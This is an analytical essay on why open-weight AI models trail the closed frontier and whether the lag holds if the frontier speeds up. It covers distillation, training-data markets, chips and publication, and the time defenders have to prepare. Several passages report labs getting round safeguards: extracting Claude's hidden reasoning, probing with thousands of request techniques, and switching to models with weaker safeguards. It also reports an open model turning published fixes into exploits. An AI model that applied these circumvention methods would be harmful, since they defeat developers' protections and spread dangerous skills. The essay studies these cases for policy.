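| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

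The smallest model still gets 84% on MATH. It gets 34% on GPQA, but guessing gets 25%, so it kept only about a fifth of R1's lead over guessing. The conditions were favourable, because DeepSeek could see R1's complete reasoning. On the other hand, the leading open developers aren't trying to copy a closed model into a tiny one, and a model as large as Kimi K3 should lose less of the original's ability.

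Epoch AI also estimates that without distillation, a Qwen model would have needed several times as much pre-training compute to reach the same score on GPQA, and at least a hundred times as much on MATH. The large gap between these estimates suggests that narrow tests can exaggerate the benefit. For broad ability, Epoch AI looks at cases such as Olmo 3, an open American model that beat the best open models of its size using a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation saves several-fold but less than the tenfold that followers would need. A fourfold saving, for example, would shrink a tenfold disadvantage to 2.5-fold.

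American developers forbid rivals to do this, but accuse them of doing it on a huge scale. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company said that three Chinese developers had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had traced further campaigns to seven Chinese labs, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives much larger numbers:

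| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
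| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |

The seventh lab, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Better detection may explain some of the increase since February. Anthropic says it identified each lab with high confidence, but it competes with these labs, and outsiders can't check most of its evidence.

Followers can switch to a new teacher quickly. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. A frontier release therefore almost immediately improves the data that followers can collect. Collecting the data takes longer. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that one Alibaba campaign ran for about six weeks. Training then takes additional time.

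Distillation may also spread abilities that nobody set out to copy. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distilling a frontier model can help another model acquire dangerous skills in biology or hacking, even when the exchanges hardly mention those subjects. Its explanation is that general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task.

### The dispute over how much distillation matters

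In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI call distillation the "core" of Chinese companies' AI development, rather than just a supplement. Nathan Lambert had reached nearly the opposite view in February, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He thought distillation helped, especially with skills a lab had no set-up of its own to train, but wasn't crucial, and that its effect on the lag would be hard to measure.

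Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. Moonshot's and MiniMax's came to perhaps 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. But a rival's outputs are tricky to use, and researchers have often found that training on a particular model's outputs makes the new model worse. Lambert also argued that distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate its own attempts, and that this takes most of the computing.

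The quantities have grown since then. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were each 10,000 to 25,000 tokens long, as Lambert assumed, they totaled 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. A closed model can also help with reinforcement learning without supplying the attempts. Anthropic reports that Z.ai used Claude to write tasks, provide solutions and judge outputs, and that Alibaba used it to develop training environments. A follower still has to run the training on its own chips, but it can get the tasks and the grading from a closed model.

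Kimi K3 became the main test case. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that distillation had contributed relatively little at most, and that Moonshot was solving many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By the end of September, OpenAI was alleging wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). The American agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

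The dates limit how much Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, American export controls then took it off the market until the end of that month, and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July. Data from those few weeks could have improved the last stages of K3's training, but can hardly account for its enormous base model. Older Claude models had more time to contribute. The agencies are also careless about dates when they list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. R1 came out more than six months before GPT-5, so DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 only for later updates.

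None of these disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Some followers manage without distilling anyone else's models, as Microsoft AI (2026) did when it trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch. Microsoft ranks the model among the strongest of its size in science and coding, but the company isn't short of chips, so this doesn't show that a poorer developer could do the same. The best evidence would be a comparison of one large model trained with and without a rival's outputs, but none seems to be public. For now, Epoch AI's several-fold saving is the most useful estimate, and it means that distillation is important to followers but doesn't replace computing power.

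Developers can also train open models on data from other open models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used data from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 in the later training of its open model Inkling. This was legal, but using GPT or Claude the same way would have broken their developers' terms. If the Chinese models were themselves trained on data from closed ones, American open developers would be getting frontier abilities indirectly. That may be one reason American open models trail Chinese ones.

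### Buying training material

Some of what closed labs train on is for sale, including training environments. An environment for teaching a model to use a computer might be a working copy of a popular website. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that building these copies takes so much routine programming that labs have outsourced much of it. The sellers include new startups and older data companies such as Mercor and Surge. If they resell an environment after a leading lab has paid for its development, that lab's spending subsidises its followers. Lambert describes trailing labs benefiting in this way by buying environments later at a steep discount.

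His visits to Chinese labs in spring 2026 suggest that it often doesn't. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* reports that researchers found the data industry's quality relatively poor and often preferred to build environments themselves. Alibaba and ByteDance can also use their own data-labelling teams. The two accounts are compatible if labs buy some environments and build others, but nobody has published the proportions.

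Quality is a problem for every buyer, because a faulty environment teaches a model the wrong things and can ruin a training run. There are also few good suppliers, and Lawfare cites an industry count in which four American companies have more than 75% of the market. Exclusive contracts or a ban on sales to China could therefore block this route more easily than anyone can block distillation.

A developer without good data may distil instead. The newsletter Interconnect argues that independent labs such as Moonshot and DeepSeek distil out of desperation, while labs inside large companies can use data from the rest of the company. Anthropic's September figures fit this explanation poorly, since Alibaba, a very large company, ran the biggest distillation campaign.

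### Followers' own research and chips

Followers have to use their own computing to train on whatever they copy or buy. Anthropic outspends MiniMax and Z.ai combined by more than ten to one, which shows how little computing some followers have. The gap between the United States and China is smaller, at about five to one. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%.

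Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* reports that Chinese startups rent computing power from domestic cloud companies and are also building data centres. The labs that Lambert visited would all buy more Nvidia chips if they could, but American export controls restrict those purchases. Moonshot reportedly trained K3 on advanced Nvidia chips despite the controls, and a White House official says it used some of them in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

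Epoch AI doubts that followers can make up for having less computing power with better ideas. Labs spend most of their computing on experiments, so those with more chips can test more ideas. Some innovations, including the transformer (the design behind modern language models), save more computing in larger models. Leading labs can also pay more for talent, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for local prices. OpenAI and Google developed most of the biggest innovations, including reasoning models.

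Followers also make advances of their own. Moonshot says changes to K3's design, data and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing into ability. One of those changes builds on Gated Delta Networks, which researchers introduced in late 2024 and which Lambert says academia did much to develop. Moonshot could have made this improvement regardless of what closed labs were doing. But closed labs find efficiencies too, and can read the same papers, so the 2.5-fold gain didn't necessarily narrow the gap.

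Lambert suggests two other advantages. Catching up costs less than inventing the next approach, and Chinese labs have had fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their chips free for training. The second advantage may fade if their models become as popular as K3.

A shortage of funding could slow open developers even if the frontier kept advancing. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert predicts that Chinese open developers will be the first to have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of the year, and that the effect on their models will appear three to nine months later. Open models also have some influence on the frontier, because cheap open models reduce closed companies' profits and therefore the money they can invest in the next frontier model.

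### The decision to publish

A developer can catch up with the frontier without releasing an open model. ByteDance, a leading Chinese developer whose Doubao models are popular in China, keeps its models closed. If it caught up with OpenAI, the lag of open models would not change.

Developers also change their minds about whether to release open models. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Meta later reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth, an open Llama 4 model, in favour of a closed one. By April 2026 its next models were expected to be closed, with open versions to follow "eventually". Baidu moved from closed to open, releasing ERNIE 4.5 as an open model after the success of R1.

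From mid-2024 Alibaba published most of its Qwen models but kept the best ones closed, and in April 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that it was becoming more closed. But then, three days after K3's launch, Alibaba introduced an early version of the 2.4-trillion-weight Qwen3.8 and promised to publish the weights, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Competition between open developers may have influenced that promise more than anything a closed company did.

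Lambert says Chinese labs first published their weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. Publishing also suits a company with too few chips, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out. A developer with plenty of chips and paying customers has less reason to publish. Politics in China currently favours openness. Xi Jinping publicly committed the country to open-source AI the week Moonshot unveiled K3.

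Developers that do publish their weights have done so soon after launch. Moonshot scheduled the release of K3's weights for 11 days after the model's launch. Z.ai took 14 days with GLM-5.3, from 14 to 28 August, and said it had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's cyber abilities. The licence allows commercial use, but organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before they offer the model to others as a service. Z.ai also held back GLM-5.4 for safety work, so such delays may become normal as models become more dangerous.

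The Chinese government could lengthen the lag between closed and open models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Models already online could therefore stay there, but a new one might need a licence first, which would delay its release and let the government block it.

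### What closed developers can block

Closed developers can do little to stop others from learning that a method works, so most of their defences are against distillation. One defence is to hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because that reasoning is valuable training data. Google's Gemini at first showed users this reasoning but soon stopped, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation was the likely reason. Claude gives users a summary of its reasoning and a coded reference to the full text.

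According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the reference, starting a new session and getting Claude to convert it back into the full reasoning. Another lab tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts on its programming interface from editing the text before Claude's encrypted reasoning, a common way to extract that reasoning.

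Restricting access has also had limited success. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but Uren describes a grey market there whose sellers supply foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents, and recruit people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person. Customers can pay 70 to 90% less than the official price, partly because some sellers also sell conversation logs to model developers for distillation. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another group. Uren thinks the June export controls on Fable 5 probably would have prevented distillation, but only because they stopped almost everyone from using the model.

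Safeguards can stop developers from distilling a particular skill from one model, but the developers may then turn to another. Z.ai tried to distil Fable's cyber abilities before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because Z.ai's staff thought both had weaker safeguards. Protecting a skill therefore requires strong safeguards on every model that has it.

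Keeping a model off the general market is more effective. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. But a company that withholds a model gives up sales, and followers may still benefit indirectly. Labs use internal models to generate training data for the ones they sell, so anyone who distils the public model gets some of the private model's ability.

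Announcing a withheld model also shows competitors what is possible. About four months after Mythos Preview appeared, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came within five points of it on Epoch AI's cyber index, although Z.ai had no reported access to it. Z.ai could still learn from other closed models during that time, so this case is not a full test of withholding a model as a defence.

### Which links carry the frontier's speed

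| Link | What followers get | Time it takes | Does a faster frontier speed it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Answers, reasoning, tasks and marking | A day to switch teachers, weeks to collect data, then training | Yes, while the best models are on sale |
| Working out the method | Proof that it works, and clues about how | Experiments, then perhaps three months of training | Yes for new techniques, hardly for bigger models |
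| Bought training material | Data and environments | Unknown | Partly, if sellers offer it to followers |
| Own research and chips | Their own improvements, and the means to use everyone else's | Continuous | No |
| Publication | Nothing new, but the public gets the weights | About two weeks, or never | No |

Distillation, copied methods and bought material can partly replace one another, so closing one route slows followers less than its share of their progress would suggest. Every open model also needs chips and a decision to publish, and nothing can replace either. If the frontier sped up, followers would soon have better models to distil and more techniques to copy, but no more chips to train with. How well they could keep up would then depend on how much computing power they needed to adopt each advance.

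## Whether the lag holds when the frontier changes speed

Since September 2024, the closed frontier has gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the lag has been fairly steady. The steady lag is weak evidence that a faster frontier would speed up open models, because while the frontier's speed is constant, open developers can keep a steady lag whether they copy closed models or work independently. The frontier has clearly changed speed only once since 2023.

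### Four rules that produce the same lag

In the equations below, F is the best closed score, O is the best open score, v is the frontier's speed in points a year, and dO/dt is the speed of open models.

1. Copying at a fixed delay: O(t) = F(t − L). Open models repeat the frontier's scores L years later, as in the fixed-lag formula.
2. Closing the gap: dO/dt = k(F − O). Open models gain k points a year for every point they are behind.
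3. Independent progress: dO/dt = u. Open models gain u points a year whatever the frontier does. If u happens to equal v, the lag is constant.
4. A mixture: dO/dt = u + k(F − O). Open developers make some progress of their own and also learn from the frontier.

When open developers are closing the gap, they improve faster the further behind they are, because they have more to learn from. With k = 2 and a gap of 7 points, they gain 14 points a year. If the frontier also gains 14 points a year, the gap stays at 7. In general, the gap settles at v/k points, where open developers improve as fast as the frontier. Dividing by the frontier's speed, v, gives a lag of 1/k years, or six months here. This lag doesn't depend on v, so it eventually returns to six months after any change in the frontier's speed.

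In the mixture, the gap settles at (v − u)/k points and the lag at (1 − u/v)/k years. With u = 7, k = 1 and v = 14, the lag is also six months. But here the lag grows when the frontier's speed, v, rises, because the followers' own research covers a smaller share of the progress they need and they have to learn more from the frontier.

The economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed both models, copying at a fixed delay and closing the gap, in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966) to describe how quickly people put known technology to use. A better-educated workforce shortens the delay in the first model and raises k in the second. Chips and skilled researchers might do the same for AI developers. Nelson and Phelps's formula for the steady gap differs slightly because they assumed that technology grows by a constant percentage each year, whereas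 the capabilities index has risen in roughly a straight line.

Two complications apply to all four rules. Followers' speed may be limited by how much computing power they can get. Some causes of progress, such as cheaper chips or a published discovery, also help leaders and followers at the same time.

### What each rule predicts

In the earlier example, the frontier scores 160, open models score 153 and the lag is six months. Here the frontier then speeds up from 14 to 21 points a year. The table uses the values of k and u given above. The row with a ceiling assumes that followers copy after a fixed delay but can't gain more than 17 points a year. These numbers are only illustrative.

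| Rule | Open score after one year | Lag | Open score after two years | Lag | Pass-through at two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying at a fixed delay | 170.5 | 6.0 months | 191.5 | 6.0 months | 100% |
| Closing the gap | 171.0 | 5.7 months | 191.6 | 6.0 months | 98% |
| Mixture | 169.6 | 6.5 months | 188.9 | 7.5 months | 86% |
| Fixed delay with a ceiling | 168.5 | 7.1 months | 185.5 | 9.4 months | 43% |
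| Independent progress | 167.0 | 8.0 months | 181.0 | 12.0 months | 0% |

Without the speed-up, open models would score 167 after one year and 181 after two. The last column gives the share of the frontier's extra 7 points a year that open models are also gaining by then.

After one year, all five predictions are within 4 points of each other. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score is 5 points wide, so a year of data would hardly help us tell whether open models copy closed ones or improve independently. After two years, the predictions are more than 10 points apart.

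A growing lag doesn't prove that pass-through is incomplete. In the mixture, open models eventually get the whole speed-up and gain the full 21 points a year, even though their lag rises from six months and levels off near eight. With a ceiling or independent progress, the lag never stops growing. Both patterns look much the same for the first year or two.

Under the mixture, the lag would shrink towards zero if the frontier slowed to 7 points a year, because the followers' own research would match that speed.

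If the same cause speeds up both closed and open models, it can look as if the open models are copying the closed ones. Suppose cheaper chips speed up both the frontier and independent open developers to 21 points a year. Open models then score 174 after one year and 195 after two, better than under any rule in the table, without any copying. The gap stays at 7 points and the lag falls to four months. If one closed company then sped up for reasons of its own, open models would not speed up as a result.

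### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits a line with one bend to the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit bends in April 2024, when the frontier's speed rises from 8.3 points a year (90% interval 6 to 11) to 15.5 (13 to 18). The frontier therefore almost certainly sped up, but the later speed could be anything from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one.

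Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, the source of the 14-point trend, instead fits one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to older kinds of model. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024, improved by 14 points a year, and the others by 6. The two analyses probably give different dates because the bent line has no breaks, so it has to start rising more steeply some months before September 2024 to pass through the suddenly higher scores that followed.

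Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether AI progress has sped up on four measures of ability. Three, including the capabilities index, show a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and then a trend two to three times as fast. The fourth, built from the WeirdML benchmark, shows no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions that recent training has focused on. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

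The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The progress of open models after 2024 is therefore little evidence of whether they would also speed up if the frontier sped up in other fields, such as legal work.

### Did open models speed up too?

Epoch AI's September table includes open models, so readers can compare open and closed models before and after the launch of o1-preview. The period after the launch includes the jump on launch day.

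| Period | Closed frontier, points a year | Best open models, points a year | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 (GPT-4) to 12 September 2024 | 2.5 | 12.8 | 9.1 |
| 12 September 2024 to 16 July 2026 (Kimi K3) | 17.7 | 15.4 | 7.1 |

The frontier sped up by about 15 points a year and open models by less than 3, a pass-through of only 17%.

That figure is probably too low, because open models had unusually far to catch up in the first period. GPT-4 was more than 16 points ahead of the best open model when it came out. If open developers were only closing the gap, their gain of 12.8 points a year with an average gap of 9.1 implies a k of about 1.4. With the same k and the later gap of 7.1, they would have gained only about 10 points a year. They gained 15.4, so something else seems to have sped them up. It could have been methods copied from closed labs, or something that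 affected both groups, such as growing budgets.

On the other hand, the open speed-up depends on a single model, Kimi K3, which scored 5 points more than any open model before it. If the second period had ended one day earlier, before Kimi K3 came out, open models would have gained about 12.5 points a year, slightly less than in the first period. Starting the first period on the day GPT-4 came out also makes the closed frontier look slow in that period, because it leaves out the jump GPT-4 made. Epoch AI's fitted lines give an earlier speed of 6 or 8 points a year instead of 2.5.

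Shorter comparisons are even more sensitive to the choice of dates. In the May 2026 edition of the index, the best open score rose from 142.2 for DeepSeek R1's May 2025 version to 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, or 10.5 points a year. Epoch AI gives the closed models o3 and GPT-5.5 Pro 147.3 and 159.4, a rise of 11.9 points a year over nearly the same period. Open models therefore seem to have moved at almost nine-tenths of the frontier's speed. Other reasonable choices give quite different answers:

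| Models compared | Edition of the index | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open: R1 (May 2025) to Kimi K2.6 | May 2026 | 10.5 |
| Open: R1 (May 2025) to Kimi K2.6 | September 2026 | 10.1 |
| Open: R1 (January 2025) to Kimi K2.6 | September 2026 | 9.1 |
| Open: DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) to Kimi K2.6 | September 2026 | 13.6 |
| Open: R1 (May 2025) to Kimi K3 | September 2026 | 13.6 |
| Closed: o3 to GPT-5.5 Pro | May 2026 | 11.9 |
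| Closed: o3 to GPT-5.5 Pro | September 2026 | 14.4 |

DeepSeek released V3 and the original R1 25 days apart, but starting from R1 instead of V3 lowers the open speed by a third. The closed speed rose from 11.9 to 14.4 between the two editions without any new model, because new test results changed the scores of existing models. Depending on which rows they chose, someone could argue that open models improved more slowly than the frontier, at the same speed or slightly faster.

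Another problem is that a point may not mean the same thing everywhere on the index. The forum essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ because the spacing between scores comes from modelling assumptions, so a step from 115 to 130 needn't be the same increase in ability as one from 85 to 100. Open and closed models have different scores at any given time, so comparing how fast they improve assumes that a point means the same at both levels. Of the four rules, only copying at a fixed delay avoids this assumption, because if today's open models equal the closed models of six months ago, they would still do so if the scores were spaced differently.

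### From o1-preview to DeepSeek R1

Individual jumps are easier to follow than changes in slope. When OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the best closed score rose 6.6 points in one day, from 130.0 to 136.6. Four months later, R1 raised the best open score by the same amount, from V3's 133.1 to 139.7.

The whole jump arrived at once, as it would if DeepSeek were copying at a fixed delay. But gradual progress inside DeepSeek would also have looked like a jump from outside, because new models appear in steps. DeepSeek may also have been working on reasoning before September, in which case o1-preview might have brought R1 forward by less than the four months suggest, or not at all.

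On other tests, R1 also caught up with o1-preview, but open models did not keep up afterwards. The data behind Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 acceleration include METR's time horizons for models released up to November 2025. R1's horizon was 27 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview. The full version of o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes, and no open model in the data passed it until gpt-oss-120b reached 42 minutes nearly eight months later. OpenAI's o3 reached 91 minutes in April 2025, while the best open model in the data by November, Kimi K2 Thinking, reached 54. These estimates are rough, and R1's interval runs from 13 to 51 minutes.

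WeirdML gives the least favourable result for open models, none of which had caught up with o1 when *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* appeared. This shows a long lag on unusual tasks, but the benchmark can't show whether open models speed up when the frontier does. Epoch AI found no acceleration in WeirdML scores, so the frontier may not have sped up on these tasks.

Reasoning models caused a jump in the closed frontier and a faster trend afterward, but open models may have matched only the jump. A straight line through the 11 open models that set new records from R1 to Kimi K3 rises by 10.4 points a year, or 9.1 without K3. The equivalent line for closed reasoning models rises by 14 points a year. This would make sense if the jump came from a technique that others could work out, and the faster trend came partly from using ever more computing power on it, which followers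 could not match.

If open models gained only 10.4 points a year against the frontier's 14, their lag would have grown by about three months a year. The lag also grew on the capabilities index. When R1 came out, the first closed model to match or beat its score was five weeks old, and when K3 came out, the equivalent model was more than four months old. But Raschka finds that the lag shrank on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores old and new models on a common scale. On the day their weights became public, R1 was 130 days behind, K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The frontier's faster pace may therefore have carried over to open models fully on the Progress Index but only partly on the capabilities index.

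### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave only a few organisations access. In its system card, Anthropic (2026) reported a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* examines whether this was the start of a faster trend, since Anthropic seemed to have made at least half a year's normal progress in those two months.

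The evidence for a general jump at the frontier is weak. *Claude Mythos #3*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who found that Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's trend but not the trend for all companies. Claude models had been well below OpenAI's on the index, and Mythos Preview put them narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that this analysis isn't meaningful.

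Later scores fit Naam's view. In June, Anthropic publicly released an updated version of Mythos Preview, called Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards. It scored 162.5, only half a point above Epoch AI's trend line. If Mythos Preview was no better than Fable 5, it was at most 3 points, or about two and a half months, ahead of the trend in April.

In cybersecurity, the jump was much larger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts the model about seven months ahead of trend on a combined cyber index and reports a major advance in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later that month, among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has observed.

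Open models have caught up in general ability, at least on one index. Raschka's 95-day lag for K3 goes back to 23 April, the day GPT-5.5 came out, but K3 was still 5 points below Fable 5 on the Epoch index. When K3.1 Pro's weights became public on 4 November, it scored higher than Fable 5. That was seven months after Mythos Preview appeared and five months after Fable 5's public release. The five-month gap is close to the four months between o1-preview and R1.

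Open models had not caught up in cybersecurity by mid-October. GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, was 5 points below Mythos Preview and 2 below GPT-5.5. It could still do some of the same kind of work. In an October test, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. This is easier than finding a new flaw, because a published fix reveals where the flaw is.

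The cyber jump allows a rough test of the rules, but there is no clear result yet. Before the jump, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for open models released in 2025. If open developers copy at that fixed delay, one of them should match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027. If they instead stay that far behind the frontier's long-run trend, one should match it seven months later, between May and September 2027. GLM-5.3's score in mid-October is compatible with both. The lag also seems to have been shrinking, which makes the test harder to interpret. GLM-5.2, released in June, was only four months behind on short tasks.

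Restricted access to Mythos Preview may lengthen the wait. But OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, and GLM-5.3 hadn't quite matched that either after almost six months. (A difference of 2 points could be noise.)

### If AI systems speed up AI research

Leading companies increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to the website Globaia. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index and includes unreleased models. METR also said the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

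This kind of speed-up might help open models less than the arrival of reasoning models did. OpenAI had to sell o1-preview to earn money from it, which showed everyone that the method worked, but a company can use an AI researcher privately for months. Running thousands of copies also takes more chips than followers have. Still, the company eventually sells the models its AI researchers helped build, and others can then study them, distil them or use them for their own research.

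In Epoch AI's April essay, Anson Ho suggested that automated research could widen the capabilities gap. He thought the gains from automation were perhaps noticeable by then but not yet "game-changing", and that they would probably become so within a few years.

In an early 2026 essay for Interconnects, Nathan Lambert called it "overblown" to claim that self-improving AI would give closed labs an unassailable advantage. He expects fast progress across the whole industry, and points out that new products, such as agents that work in the background, can run on open models too.

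Ho predicts a wider gap, while Lambert denies that the lead will become impossible to challenge. Both could be right if, for example, the lag grew from six months to nine. Lambert also expects two changes that would reduce how much a faster frontier speeds up open models. He expects closed labs to wait longer before selling access to their best models, partly to prevent distillation, and open developers to eventually stop chasing Claude and GPT on general indexes and concentrate on cheaper, specialised models. That shift by open developers would make open models fall behind the frontier because their developers had chosen other goals.

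Under the mixture rule, the disagreement depends on whether followers' own research also speeds up and how quickly they learn from the frontier. Suppose automated research doubles the frontier's speed from 14 to 28 points a year, with u = 7 and k = 1 as before. The lag then settles at nine months instead of six. If followers' own research also doubles in speed, because they too can use good AI researchers, the lag stays at six months. If their research doesn't speed up and secrecy halves the rate at which they learn from the frontier, the lag settles at 18 months. Access to the best models affects both u and k, since followers can use those models for research as well as learn from them.

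All of this assumes that the frontier settles at a new constant speed. If each model makes the next one easier to build, the speed could keep rising. Suppose the frontier's speed doubled every year and open models always copied it six months later. The lag would stay at six months, but open models would always improve at about 71% of the frontier's current speed, and the gap in points would grow without limit. A widening gap in scores would not by itself show that Ho was right.

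Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, offers an early test. It scored 368 on the index that Raschka uses, and the best open model, K3.1 Pro, had 337. If the lag is between 64 days, as it was for K3.1 Pro, and 130 days, as it was for R1, an open model should reach 368 between mid-January and mid-March 2027.

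## Preparation time and the case for keeping closed models ahead

If an open model reaches the level of Claude Fable 5.2 between mid-January and mid-March 2027, people worried about what Fable 5.2 can do will have had two to four months to prepare. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) calls this kind of period an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI. A faster frontier shortens the time for some kinds of preparation but not for others.

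### The adaptation buffer

Toner points out that training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, while matching a level that somebody has already reached gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024). A government can track the few developers at the frontier. But to stop a particular ability from ever spreading, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, it would have to watch smaller and smaller organisations and eventually private individuals. Toner thinks this would be invasive and ineffective. She would rather delay the spread a little and use the time to strengthen defences.

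The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were close to doing so. The preparation window between a closed model and an open one is therefore only the last part of the buffer. People can lengthen the buffer by forecasting capabilities better, so that it starts earlier, or by delaying open models.

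Anthropic tried to use such a window in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

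Much useful preparation doesn't need AI. Toner's suggestions include teaching infrastructure operators about the coming threats, planning how to recover from large cyberattacks and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. She presents these as rough examples of the effort required, since she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or pandemic preparedness.

### Time per capability and time until release

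In the earlier example with a fixed lag, defenders still had six months between the release of the closed model at level 174 and the release of the open one when the frontier moved faster. But the open model came out in month 14 instead of month 18.

Whether the window or the release date matters more depends on when a defensive project can start. Three imaginary projects, all meant to protect against a model at level 174, show the difference:

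- Checking important software with the new closed model takes five months and can't start until that model exists. It finishes one month before the open model arrives, whether the frontier gains 14 or 21 points a year.
- Rebuilding that software with the closed model's help takes eight months. It finishes two months late at either speed.
- Building a factory for protective equipment takes 15 months but can start today. It finishes three months early with the slower frontier and one month late with the faster one.

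A longer lag, but not a slower frontier, would save the second project. A faster frontier harms only the third project.

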